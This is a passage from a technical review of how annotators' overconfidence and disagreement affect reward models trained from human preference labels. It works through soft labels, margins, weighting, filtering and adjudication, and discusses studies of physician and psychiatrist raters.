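What happens when many physicians label the same pair is less obvious. If 75% of them choose B and write 0.95, the other 25% choose A, which amounts to writing 0.05 for B. The loss depends only on the average label, here 0.725. The table compares the possibilities:

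| Labels on one pair | Average label for B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Many hard labels, 75% for B | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| One soft label for B, stated confidence 75% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| One soft label for B, stated confidence 95% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Many soft labels, stated confidence 75%, 75% for B | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Many soft labels, stated confidence 95%, 75% for B | 0.725 | 0.97 |

With many independent labels, overconfidence still nearly doubles the gap, from 0.51 to 0.97. Both gaps are smaller than the 1.10 that hard labels would give, because soft labels count doubt twice, once in each physician's stated probability and once in the disagreement between physicians. The large gap of 2.94 remains only if no other physician contradicts the confident label.

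An expert's overconfidence can easily get into a reward model because many pairs may have just one annotator, or the developer may filter out dissent. Suppose four of five physicians choose B and one chooses A, all with 95% confidence. Their labels average 0.77, which gives a reward gap of 1.21. If the developer keeps only the three ratings closest to one another, as NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer preference datasets, the average becomes 0.95 and the gap 2.94. Such filtering raised the agreement between annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference from a weighted kappa of 0.49 to 0.84.

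There is also no contradicting label if all the physicians make the same mistake, for example because they rely on the same database. In that case soft labels are safer than hard ones, because a unanimous hard label pushes the reward gap up without limit, while a soft label of 0.95 stops it at 2.94. So concern about overconfidence isn't a good reason to avoid recording confidence.

Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer-grained labels help a reward model learn from limited data, assuming the labels are right on average. For each pair, the expected label must equal the share of the population that prefers B. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd. Individual labels can still be far too strong, as long as the errors cancel out. Overconfident experts violate the assumption if they all tend to write 0.95 when 75% of the population prefers B.

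The paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. If every physician followed this instruction perfectly, all of them would write 0.75 for B, even those who prefer A, and doubt would no longer be counted twice. But physicians would have to predict their colleagues' choices, so one who wrongly assumes that everyone uses the same database would still write too strong a label.

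### Margins and weights

Llama 2 used preference strength in another way. Its loss for helpfulness subtracts a margin m from the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer:

loss = −ln σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected − m)

Meta tried two sets of margins. In the larger set, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure".

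A margin inflates the gap even when physicians contradict one another. If 75% choose B, 25% choose A, and everyone gives the same rating, the average loss is

−0.75 ln σ(d − m) − 0.25 ln σ(−d − m)

With no margin, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.10, as before. With a margin of 1, it is lowest at 1.78, and with a margin of 3, at 3.70, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a 98% preference for B. So if overconfidence makes every physician write "significantly better" instead of "slightly better", the gap roughly doubles, even though the same number of them chose B.

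In Meta's test, margins raised the reward model's overall agreement with annotators only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the smaller set of margins and 62.9% with the larger set. They also pushed scores toward two extremes, and the larger margins did so more. Meta warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and recommends investing in reward calibration. Agreement rates can't reveal this problem because they depend only on which answer scores higher, not by how much.

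Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the ordinary loss by 1 when the annotator rated the chosen answer "slightly better", by 2 for "better" and by 3 for "much better". If all annotators inflate their ratings equally, the multiplier cancels out and the reward model still learns a 75% preference for B. But suppose each annotator's rating enters training separately, the 75% who choose B say "slightly better", and the 25% who choose A say "much better". Each side then has a total weight of 0.75 (0.75 × 1 and 0.25 × 3), so the confident minority offsets the majority and the reward model learns that the answers are equally good.

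NVIDIA's researchers averaged the ratings in their datasets before training, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Ratings of 1, 1 and 3 average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so one strong rating doubles the pair's weight. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7%, against 91.5% for those trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss. So strength ratings evidently contain useful information, even if some are too strong.

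Some developers use preference strength to decide which pairs to keep. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference but trained only on the top two, which it treated as equal. Under such a rule, an expert who rates 80% of pairs as "better" or above contributes twice as many labels as an equally accurate colleague who rates 40% of them that way. Confidence therefore affects whose labels are used in training, even though the final labels are hard.

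### Adjudication and extra weight

When annotators disagree, a vendor may ask them to discuss the item until they settle on one label. This process, called adjudication, can favor people who refuse to change their minds. In a hypothetical panel of three physicians who are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If the most confident physician always prevails, and confidence has nothing to do with accuracy, the final label is right only 75% of the time. Yielding to confidence can be sensible when it does track accuracy, as it did to some extent among the dermatologists. But adjudication also erases the record of a two-to-one split, so the reward model is trained on one label that looks undisputed.

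Developers may also give experts more weight from the start, for instance by assigning them a higher value of the reliability parameter that Liu, Shi and Sun describe. Suppose one expert prefers A and two lay annotators, each with a reliability of 1, prefer B. If the expert's reliability is set to 2, the three labels cancel and the best-fitting reward gap is zero. If it is set any higher, the best-fitting model scores A above B. This weighting is appropriate if the developer has measured the expert's reliability, but not if the number comes from credentials or from how certain the expert sounds. Liu, Shi and Sun also point out that one number per person can be misleading, since an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompts and unreliable on others. With a single number, a cardiologist rated highly for reliability on heart medication would also outvote others on dermatology.

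Experts can influence labels they never wrote if a vendor uses their judgments to check other annotators' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes this as currently the main method of quality control, but argues that it works poorly for preferences because annotators can legitimately differ. If the expert is confidently wrong, colleagues who were right will look careless, and the vendor may retrain or dismiss them. The paper proposes instead checking whether annotators label an item the same way when they see it again. This avoids assuming that the expert is right, but an expert who makes the same mistake every time would still pass.

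### What a larger gap does

An inflated gap also affects pairs of answers that nobody compared. Suppose answer C about dabigatran is better than B, and B is better than A. In both comparisons, the physicians are right 75% of the time but write a soft label of 0.95 that nobody contradicts. The reward model adds the two gaps to get the difference between C and A. With calibrated labels, the sum is 2.20, which implies a 90% preference for C, or odds of 9 to 1. With the overconfident labels, it is 5.89, which implies a 99.7% preference, or odds of 361 to 1.

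Strong preferences cause a different problem when one probability is close to 100% and the other is close to 0%. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that a small change in either can then greatly change the third preference they imply. In their example, option 1 beats option 3 99% of the time, and option 3 beats option 2 only 2% of the time. Options 1 and 2 are both far better than option 3, so the comparison between them depends on the difference between two large gaps. If training yields 98.01% instead of 99% for the first preference, the implied chance that option 1 beats option 2 is 50%. If it yields 99.99%, their formula gives 99.5% (the paper prints 96%).

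Small differences in experts' excess certainty can matter. Suppose one physician prefers A to a bad answer with 95% confidence, and another prefers B to the same bad answer with 99% confidence. The reward model then gives B an 84% probability of beating A, though neither physician compared A with B. If both preferences deserved only 75% confidence, the model should have rated A and B equally.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether a trained chatbot behaves this way. They made artificial datasets comparing dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and varied how often the second beat the third. No dataset compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on each dataset with DPO and asked it for its preference 200 times. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's learned preferences from near 0% to near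 100%, but not always where the formula predicted. They suspect the mismatch came from the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. The experiment shows that strong labels can make a chatbot's preferences unstable, but it didn't involve experts or wrong answers.

The reward gap next influences how the chatbot answers. Its effect depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun give the policy that is optimal under this penalty: the probability of each answer is its probability under the starting model times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. For two answers to the same question, this means

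new odds of B over A = old odds × e^(d/β)

If β is 1, a calibrated gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds by 3, and the inflated gap of 2.94 multiplies them by 19. If β is 0.5, the factors are 9 and 361, so a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would give B 90% of the time with the calibrated gap and 99.7% of the time with the inflated gap. If the physicians had confidently chosen the wrong answer, the chatbot would give that answer 99.7% of the time.

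### Even and uneven overconfidence

This may be less serious than it sounds, because the scale of the rewards is partly arbitrary. If overconfidence multiplies every gap by the same factor, the answers keep their order. Multiplying β by that factor then restores the original chatbot exactly, because only d/β matters. In the example the factor is 2.68, so a β of 2.68 would turn the odds of 19 back into 3.

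Developers may make this correction without knowing it. Meta rescaled Llama 2's reward scores to a standard spread before adding the penalty, which removes any common factor. Other developers try several values of β and keep the one that produces the best chatbot. They have to adjust for scale anyway, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range. For example, the best reward model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7.

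An evenly inflated reward model can still mislead someone who reads its score gaps as probabilities. *WildReward* (2026) found that its reward model was right 87% of the time on the roughly half of its predictions with a score gap above 0.2, and suggests combining the model with stronger models or human experts. If a developer sent only the pairs with small gaps to an expert, inflated gaps would let too many doubtful pairs skip review, but the developer could fix this by raising the threshold.

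No single β or threshold can fix uneven overconfidence. Suppose physicians and lawyers are both right 75% of the time, but the physicians report 75% confidence and the lawyers report 95%. With a β of 1 and soft labels that nobody contradicts, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 3 on medical questions and by 19 on legal ones. Raising β to 2.68 corrects the legal questions but reduces the medical factor to 1.5. A chatbot that started with even odds would then give the better medical answer 60% of the time instead of 75%.

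If experts in one field are more overconfident than experts in another, the reward model can even reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a truck driver asks whether it is safe and legal to keep working while taking a new drug. Answer A is better on the medicine and answer B is better on the law. The reward model has learned to judge medical quality from physicians and legal quality from lawyers, and it adds the two scores. If the correct preferences are 80% for A on the medicine and 75% for B on the law, A should win by 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29 in log-odds. But if the lawyers' labels give B a 95% preference on the law, B wins by 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55, an 83% preference for the wrong answer. A would still have won if the physicians had inflated their log-odds by the same factor as the lawyers.

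The evidence on experts' calibration suggests that their overconfidence is usually uneven. On harder cases, the internists' confidence fell much less than their accuracy, and the most confident lawyers were also the most overconfident. Labels with this pattern would inflate the gaps most on the questions where experts know least. Vendors' conventions for what counts as "much better" could add differences between subjects. A correction based on stated confidence could handle a pattern like the one in the earlier table of 400 invented judgments, but it would fail if "95% sure" meant 75% accuracy in one subject and 90% in another.

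### The missing experiment

A search of arXiv preprints posted since January 2025 found no study that measured annotators' calibration and then trained a reward model on their labels, though one search can easily miss relevant work. The closest results it found measured the calibration of models, not annotators. On a benchmark with known better answers, the stated confidence of WildReward's model differed from its accuracy by less than three percentage points on average, but the model learned from ordinary users' interactions, not experts' judgments. *Judging with Confidence* checked its AI judges against the distribution of human preferences. The Llama 2 report calls its reward models well calibrated because their scores rose with human reviewers' quality ratings. Neither of these last two checks would detect overconfidence that the human judges shared, because both use human judgments as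 the standard.

HelpSteer3-Preference has much of what a direct test would need, including specialist annotators, strength ratings and trained reward models. On RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model can spot errors despite differences in style, a model trained on the more hedged multilingual ratings scored 82.4%, and an English model trained on the stronger general, science and coding ratings scored 79.9%. But on JudgeBench, which also tests whether a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the English model scored higher, at 73.7% to 69.4%. The two sets of ratings also differed in language, prompts and vendor, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the difference on RM-Bench to the English model's stronger preference for long answers. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the stronger ratings were overconfident, or whether any overconfidence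 reached the reward model.

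## How informative are annotators' own ratings of how sure they are?

Annotators' ratings of how sure they are contain some information that can improve a reward model, but in an experiment that tried both, agreement among several annotators helped far more. The studies of this question tested whether the ratings are useful in training, not whether the annotators were well calibrated. Most of the annotators also weren't experts, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about expert overconfidence.

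### What a strength rating measures

A physician who marks an answer "much better" may mean that it is better by a lot or that they are very sure it is better. Or they may use "much better" for most pairs. A developer who sees only the label can't tell which of these is true.

What the rating mostly reflects depends partly on the question annotators are asked. HelpSteer2-Preference asked them how much better one answer was than the other. Its annotators also scored the helpfulness of each answer on a five-point scale, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the averaged strength ratings and the differences in helpfulness. For 93% of the strongest preferences, the helpfulness scores differed by three or four points. So the strength ratings seem to have measured mainly how much better annotators thought one answer was, rather than how sure they were. An annotator's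 strength ratings and helpfulness scores can agree even when the annotator is wrong about which answer is better.

In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), annotators chose which of two pieces of music followed the instructions better and which had better musical quality, and gave a separate confidence rating for each choice. Most ratings were high. Confidence averaged about 3.7 when both choices favored the same piece, and 3.2 to 3.3 when the choices conflicted. Annotators may have noticed the harder cases, since closely matched pieces are more likely to split the two choices. But an overall impression of each piece may also have influenced both ratings.

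Using confidence ratings assumes that annotators can report on their own judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested a related ability, whether annotators keep track of their own choices. Fifty online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers. Four times per person, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant picked a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

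The result suggests that a fluent written justification is weak evidence that an annotator was sure. However, some participants may have trusted the page or not bothered to object, and someone can miss a swap without being badly calibrated.

### Keeping the doubtful labels

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early RLHF paper from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired freelancers and vendors' staff to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The annotators used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

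Because annotators may use the rating scale differently, the researchers labeled some of the comparisons themselves and used those labels to calculate a threshold for each annotator. Above that threshold, they expected the annotator to agree with them 80% of the time on average. A cautious annotator might reach 80% with ratings close to the middle of the scale, while an overconfident one might reach it only at the ends. This is a simple way to correct for overconfidence, but it requires enough comparisons with a trusted answer for every annotator.

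The researchers used the thresholds to filter the data they used to compare finished reward models. They also tried filtering the training data, but this generally made reward models less accurate. Labels below the threshold helped less than labels above it, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The researchers don't report the size of these effects.

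These results make sense if confidence was informative but doubtful labels were still right more often than not. An experiment by Wu also suggests that close calls matter in training. Wu flipped the labels on 30% of the pairs in a public preference dataset. The reward model learned almost nothing when the flipped pairs were those with the smallest reward gaps, but flipping those with the largest gaps did little harm. Flipping every label in a group does more damage than ordinary doubt would, but a developer who discards close calls is probably losing useful data.

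The summarization project judged annotators by how often they agreed with the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on the same kind of comparison, after training in which they saw some of the researchers' choices and the reasons for them. Annotators who reported high confidence may therefore have been partly confident that they knew what the researchers would say. Where three annotators had labeled the same pair, their most common choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. But most pairs had only one label, because the researchers wanted as many pairs as possible.

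Annotators' confidence ratings seem fairly informative in other kinds of labeling. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites studies that found these ratings usually reliable, but also studies in which unskilled annotators overestimated themselves. It isn't clear whether specialists' ratings would be reliable or inflated on questions just outside their specialty.

### What filtering hides

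HelpSteer2-Preference excludes doubtful labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs where those ratings were more than two points apart (10% of tasks) or had an average that rounded to zero.

Together, these rules leave only pairs on which all the ratings used favor the same answer. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so two ratings that favor different answers can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Three ratings made up of −1s and 1s, with at least one of each, average −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped.

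Even if two of five physicians say that A is "much better", the pair looks unanimous after the filter drops their ratings and keeps the other three. One could test the annotators' calibration by checking whether colleagues agree with a "much better" more often than with a "slightly better", but in the filtered data the agreement is 100% in both cases.

Individual ratings, however, sometimes conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotators' helpfulness scores behind HelpSteer2. On 15% of the pairs, two annotators favored opposite answers, each by at least two points. These are differences between helpfulness scores rather than ratings of preference strength, but the two were closely related once averaged.

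The strength ratings left after filtering did improve reward models. Besides the gain described earlier from weighting pairs by strength, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a gain when they started from a model that already predicted helpfulness. Weighting then raised the RewardBench score from 92.7% to 93.7%, and using strength as a margin raised it to 93.0%. However, each weight was an average across annotators who agreed, which removes much of the effect of personal habits, so the gain doesn't show how informative one annotator's rating would be.

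### Ranking each annotator's own judgments

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares an annotator's confidence ratings only with other ratings by the same person, so it doesn't assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way.

The method first groups comparisons by annotator. Within each group, it forms small rankings of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, with no two of equal strength in the same ranking. It then adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom. Training adjusts the rewards to make these rankings probable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Suppose an annotator has one clear preference and one slight preference, and the reward model gives the chosen answers leads of s₁ and s₂. The probability of the correct ranking is

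P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor is the probability that the clear preference ranks first among the three items, and the second is the probability that the slight preference then ranks above the artificial item. The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, because the artificial item's score is zero. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, P is 49%. If the two values are swapped, P is 22%. Training therefore pushes the reward model to give the clear preference the larger lead, and including the artificial item pushes both leads above zero. With one comparison, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

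Unlike a soft label or a margin, the ranking doesn't specify how much larger the lead should be. A physician who calls half of their preferences clear and a colleague who calls only a tenth of theirs clear can both supply valid rankings, so a constant tendency toward strong ratings doesn't distort the ranking. If an annotator calls every preference clear, there is nothing to rank, and training uses only their choices.

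Simulations show why it matters to keep annotators separate. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated response times, treated faster choices as stronger preferences, and made some groups of comparisons much slower than others. Without other noise, ordinary Bradley-Terry training predicted 77.7% of choices correctly. Ranking comparisons by response time within each group raised this to 82.1%, but ranking them all together lowered it to 73.3%.

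The test on real preferences used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers annotated each pair. Each annotator picked an answer or declared a tie, and said whether their preference was clear or slight. They also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justified their preferences.

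To imitate ordinary data collection, Kaufmann and colleagues picked one of the four annotations at random for each training pair and ignored ties. They trained a small Llama model 30 times with each method, on different random splits of the data. The table gives the average scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2:

| Signal used to rank strength | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
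| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 76.3% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 80.0% | 55.6% |

On RewardBench 2, stated strength added 0.6 points to the ordinary method's score, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Given the spread across training runs, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two. Agreement added 3.0 points. Response time was no better than a random ranking, perhaps because the recorded time included the extra questions and written justifications.

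Stated strength did much better than random rankings, which suggests that the ratings were informative. But part of that 5.5-point difference may be because stated strength left a third of the comparisons unranked, which avoided whatever harm bad rankings would have done there.

On held-out MultiPref pairs, stated strength scored 73.9%, compared with 70.9% for the ordinary method. Much of this gain probably came from reduced overfitting, because random rankings scored 72.2%, and the ordinary method scored 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three.

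### Why stated strength added so little

The comparison with agreement is uneven because the agreement score uses four people's choices as well as their strength ratings. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts preferences for the other answer, and divides by four. If three annotators clearly prefer B and one slightly prefers A, the score is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. Counting a slight preference as 0.25 or 0.75 instead changed the results only a little, so most of the useful information was probably in which answer people chose.

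Measuring agreement is also expensive because it requires several annotations per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues found that using agreement could match the ordinary method's final score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs, but four annotations on 70% of the pairs come to 2.8 times as many annotations as one on every pair. The experiment doesn't test whether a developer with a fixed budget for physicians would gain more from extra opinions on each pair or from extra pairs.

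Kaufmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gain from stated strength. The first is that there were too few usable rankings. With only two strength levels, a ranking can't contain more than two comparisons, and because slight preferences were more common than clear ones, 33.1% of comparisons had no partner of a different strength. The second is that people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy.

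Further tests in the same paper suggest that the shortage doesn't fully explain the result. Agreement still beat the ordinary method when limited to rankings of two, and its advantage on RewardBench 2 disappeared only when about 75% of the strength data was missing. A good signal should therefore still have helped with a third of the comparisons missing, so noise in the ratings is the more likely problem.

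Overconfidence could be part of that noise, but only if it varies between annotators or pairs. The method depends on annotators' resolution (whether they are surer when they are right), not on their calibration. If every annotator were overconfident by the same amount on every pair, the rankings would not change, so the small gain is not evidence for or against that kind of overconfidence.

Overconfidence would distort the reward model's training if it varied within one annotator's ratings. If an annotator is careful about code but says "clear" about most medical questions, even when guessing, the method would rank the medical guesses above sound but slight preferences about code. It would then train the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of the two responses when the annotator was guessing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility of a similar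 problem over time, in which working conditions change how the same person judges. If a tired annotator starts saying "clear" to finish sooner, comparing the ratings with that person's earlier ones won't correct the error. Both problems would look like random noise in the MultiPref results.

The number of clear ratings doesn't show whether the annotators were overconfident either. Two thirds of the comparisons had a partner, and half of those were clear, so at least a third of all the preferences used were clear. That would be too many if the annotators' choices were often wrong, but reasonable if they were nearly always right. Zhang and colleagues found that on 11% of MultiPref pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. If such a pair has a correct answer, at least one of the strong ratings was wrong, but people can also strongly prefer different styles without either being mistaken.

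### Experts and crowdworkers

A search found no published comparison of how often MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers call their preferences clear. The ResponseRank experiment can't provide one, because it drew annotations from both groups at random and reports no separate results for experts.

The closest comparison found is between the science and general items in HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset by Wang, Zeng and colleagues. Because the average rating was close to zero, the standard deviation is a rough measure of how strong the ratings were. It was 2.06 for science items, 2.04 for general items, 1.92 for code and 1.70 for multilingual items. Annotators with science degrees therefore gave only slightly stronger ratings than general annotators, at least after filtering. But the two groups rated different questions, so a difference in difficulty could hide a real difference in confidence.

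Neither of the earlier explanations for the weaker multilingual ratings, the vendor's training and easier prompts, fits all the data. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the other three groups, but also for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose ratings cluster around a tie and have a standard deviation of only 1.72. The code prompts came from the same older collection of chatbot conversations as the multilingual prompts, yet the code ratings were stronger. Scale AI may have changed its instructions between projects, or answers about code may differ more in quality.

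MultiPref would allow a fairer comparison, because its experts and crowdworkers rated the same pairs. If the experts chose "clear" more often, they might be overconfident, or they might see real differences that the crowdworkers missed. To tell which, someone would have to check how often each group's clear preferences were right on pairs with a known correct answer.

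## What does disagreement among experts reveal about their confidence?

Disagreement can prove that experts are overconfident even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 preference pairs, each pair has exactly one better answer, and the physicians disagree on 40 of them. On each of those 40 pairs, only one of them can be right. Even if both are right about the other 60, they have made at most 160 correct judgments out of 200, or 80%. In general, if two experts disagree on a share d of the items,

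average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

If these two physicians were 90% sure of their choices on average, that average was at least 10 points too high. The calculation doesn't show which of them was overconfident.

The experts' accuracy is probably below 80%, because they would reach 80% only if they were right every time they agreed. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 40% disagreement would mean an accuracy of about 72%. But a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that experts are well calibrated, since two physicians who rely on the same database can agree on a wrong answer.

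Larger groups of annotators allow tighter limits on their accuracy. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) uses the share of annotators outside the majority as the minimum error rate on each item. If five annotators split three to two, at least 40% of their labels are wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives another upper limit on accuracy, the square root of the average agreement rate. It assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when a colleague is right as when the colleague is wrong. For a very large group in which pairs of annotators disagree 40% of the time, this limit is √0.6, or about 77%.

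All these limits apply only if each item has a single right answer. If the better answer depends on the physician's values, two physicians who disagree may both be right by their own standards.

### Physicians grading chatbot answers

The assumption is most plausible when the question is about a medical fact. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, by Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), ten physicians graded short answers that five language models gave to fill-in-the-blank exam questions. The physicians worked independently, without joint training, and could see a reference answer. On the 200 questions that all ten graded, pairs of physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct 84.1% of the time on average, so the physicians' average accuracy was at most 92%.

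The physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently, and the agreement rate leaves out these cases. So if each answer was either correct or incorrect, at least 8% of the grades were wrong, even though the physicians had a reference answer and could abstain. But some of the disagreement may have been about when a short answer is too vague to count as correct.

Abstentions are this study's closest measure of confidence. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest, so the physicians became more cautious as the questions became harder. But they differed widely. On the hardest questions, a quarter of them abstained less than about 7% of the time and another quarter more than 41% of the time. Differences in specialty could explain this, or some physicians may have needed to feel much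 surer than others before giving a grade.

In *HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. If each case has one right answer, their average accuracy was at most about 89%. This ceiling is less certain than the one for the exam questions, because a panel of three AI models classified about 70% of the criteria as normative (about what an answer ought to do), and such criteria may not have a single right answer.

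Physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in these judgments, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% varied from case to case, so the disagreement was not mainly between strict and lenient physicians. It could still involve values. If a physician is strict only about sending people to the emergency room, for instance, that strictness is counted as case-by-case variation, together with ordinary mistakes.

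When a user's question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when there was no such uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Perhaps physicians fill in missing details differently, and each feels sure about the patient they have imagined. When the medical knowledge is uncertain, they may agree that a good answer should say so. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

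### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In mental health, there is often no later test that could show which answer was better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then independently scored every answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

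The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the reliability of a single rating. Reliability is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers. By a common rule of thumb, reliability below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | Reliability | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
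| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability was lowest for the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

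The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to messages involving hallucinations, where the mean absolute deviation between their scores was 0.602 points. The figure was 0.598 for answers about suicide and 0.461, the lowest, for answers about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Low reliability also doesn't necessarily mean that scores were far apart. Most of the averages in the table are close to 4, and if the answers really were of similar quality, even small differences between raters would make up much of the variation.

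Jafari and colleagues report no confidence ratings and no predictions by the psychiatrists of one another's scores, so we can't tell from the study whether any of them was overconfident. But two psychiatrists gave the same score only 34% of the time on average. If each item had one right score, their average accuracy was at most 67%, and average confidence above that would have been too high.

But someone who gives an answer a 4 isn't necessarily claiming to be sure that it doesn't deserve a 5. Differences in strictness also matter less in preference pairs, where the same person judges both answers. If one psychiatrist always scores a point lower than another, both will still prefer the same answer. On boundaries, C would have had no preference in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs, because both answers would have scored 2. We therefore can't infer from the low reliability how often these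 psychiatrists would disagree about which of two answers is better.

### Clinical philosophy or error?

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Rater B cared most about whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, and Rater C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. On boundaries, C gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

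The paper describes C's scores as "not miscalibration", meaning that C was applying a deliberate standard, not that C's confidence matched C's accuracy.

Some of the disagreement may have been about how to apply the written instructions. The rubric defines a 2 on boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a "clear role statement". C's demand for an explicit reminder is close to the wording for a 4. If A gave a 4 to an answer that never stated the chatbot's role, A was departing from the rubric, whatever A's philosophy. Anyone can check whether an answer contains such a statement, so that question has a right answer and the bound applies to it. The rubric is less clear about an answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep.

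Rater C gave the lowest quality scores of the three raters but the most favorable harm scores, averaging 4.73 and 4.78 on scales where 5 means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues instead say that C saw the most harm, and they argue that C's ratings were coherent because this matches the low quality scores. C may have thought that the answers were harmless but inadequate, which is a different but also coherent view. Or C may have read the harm scales backwards.

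Missing context may have contributed too, as it did in HealthBench. Rater B said they had to imagine who would receive each answer, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do."

Interviews are also weak evidence of why people gave the scores they did. In Wu's experiment, participants justified chatbot answers that they had rejected. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible sign of the same problem. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored business proposals and later wrote down their criteria, and the researchers edited a language model to imitate each expert. For seven of the nine, the model predicted the expert's scores less well when the editing used the expert's background and stated criteria than when it used the background alone. The experts may not have followed the criteria they described, or the editing method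 may have used the text poorly.

Still, A and C may truly disagree about whether a disclaimer helps someone in distress. If that is a matter of values, neither has to be wrong, and their disagreement alone can't show that either was overconfident.

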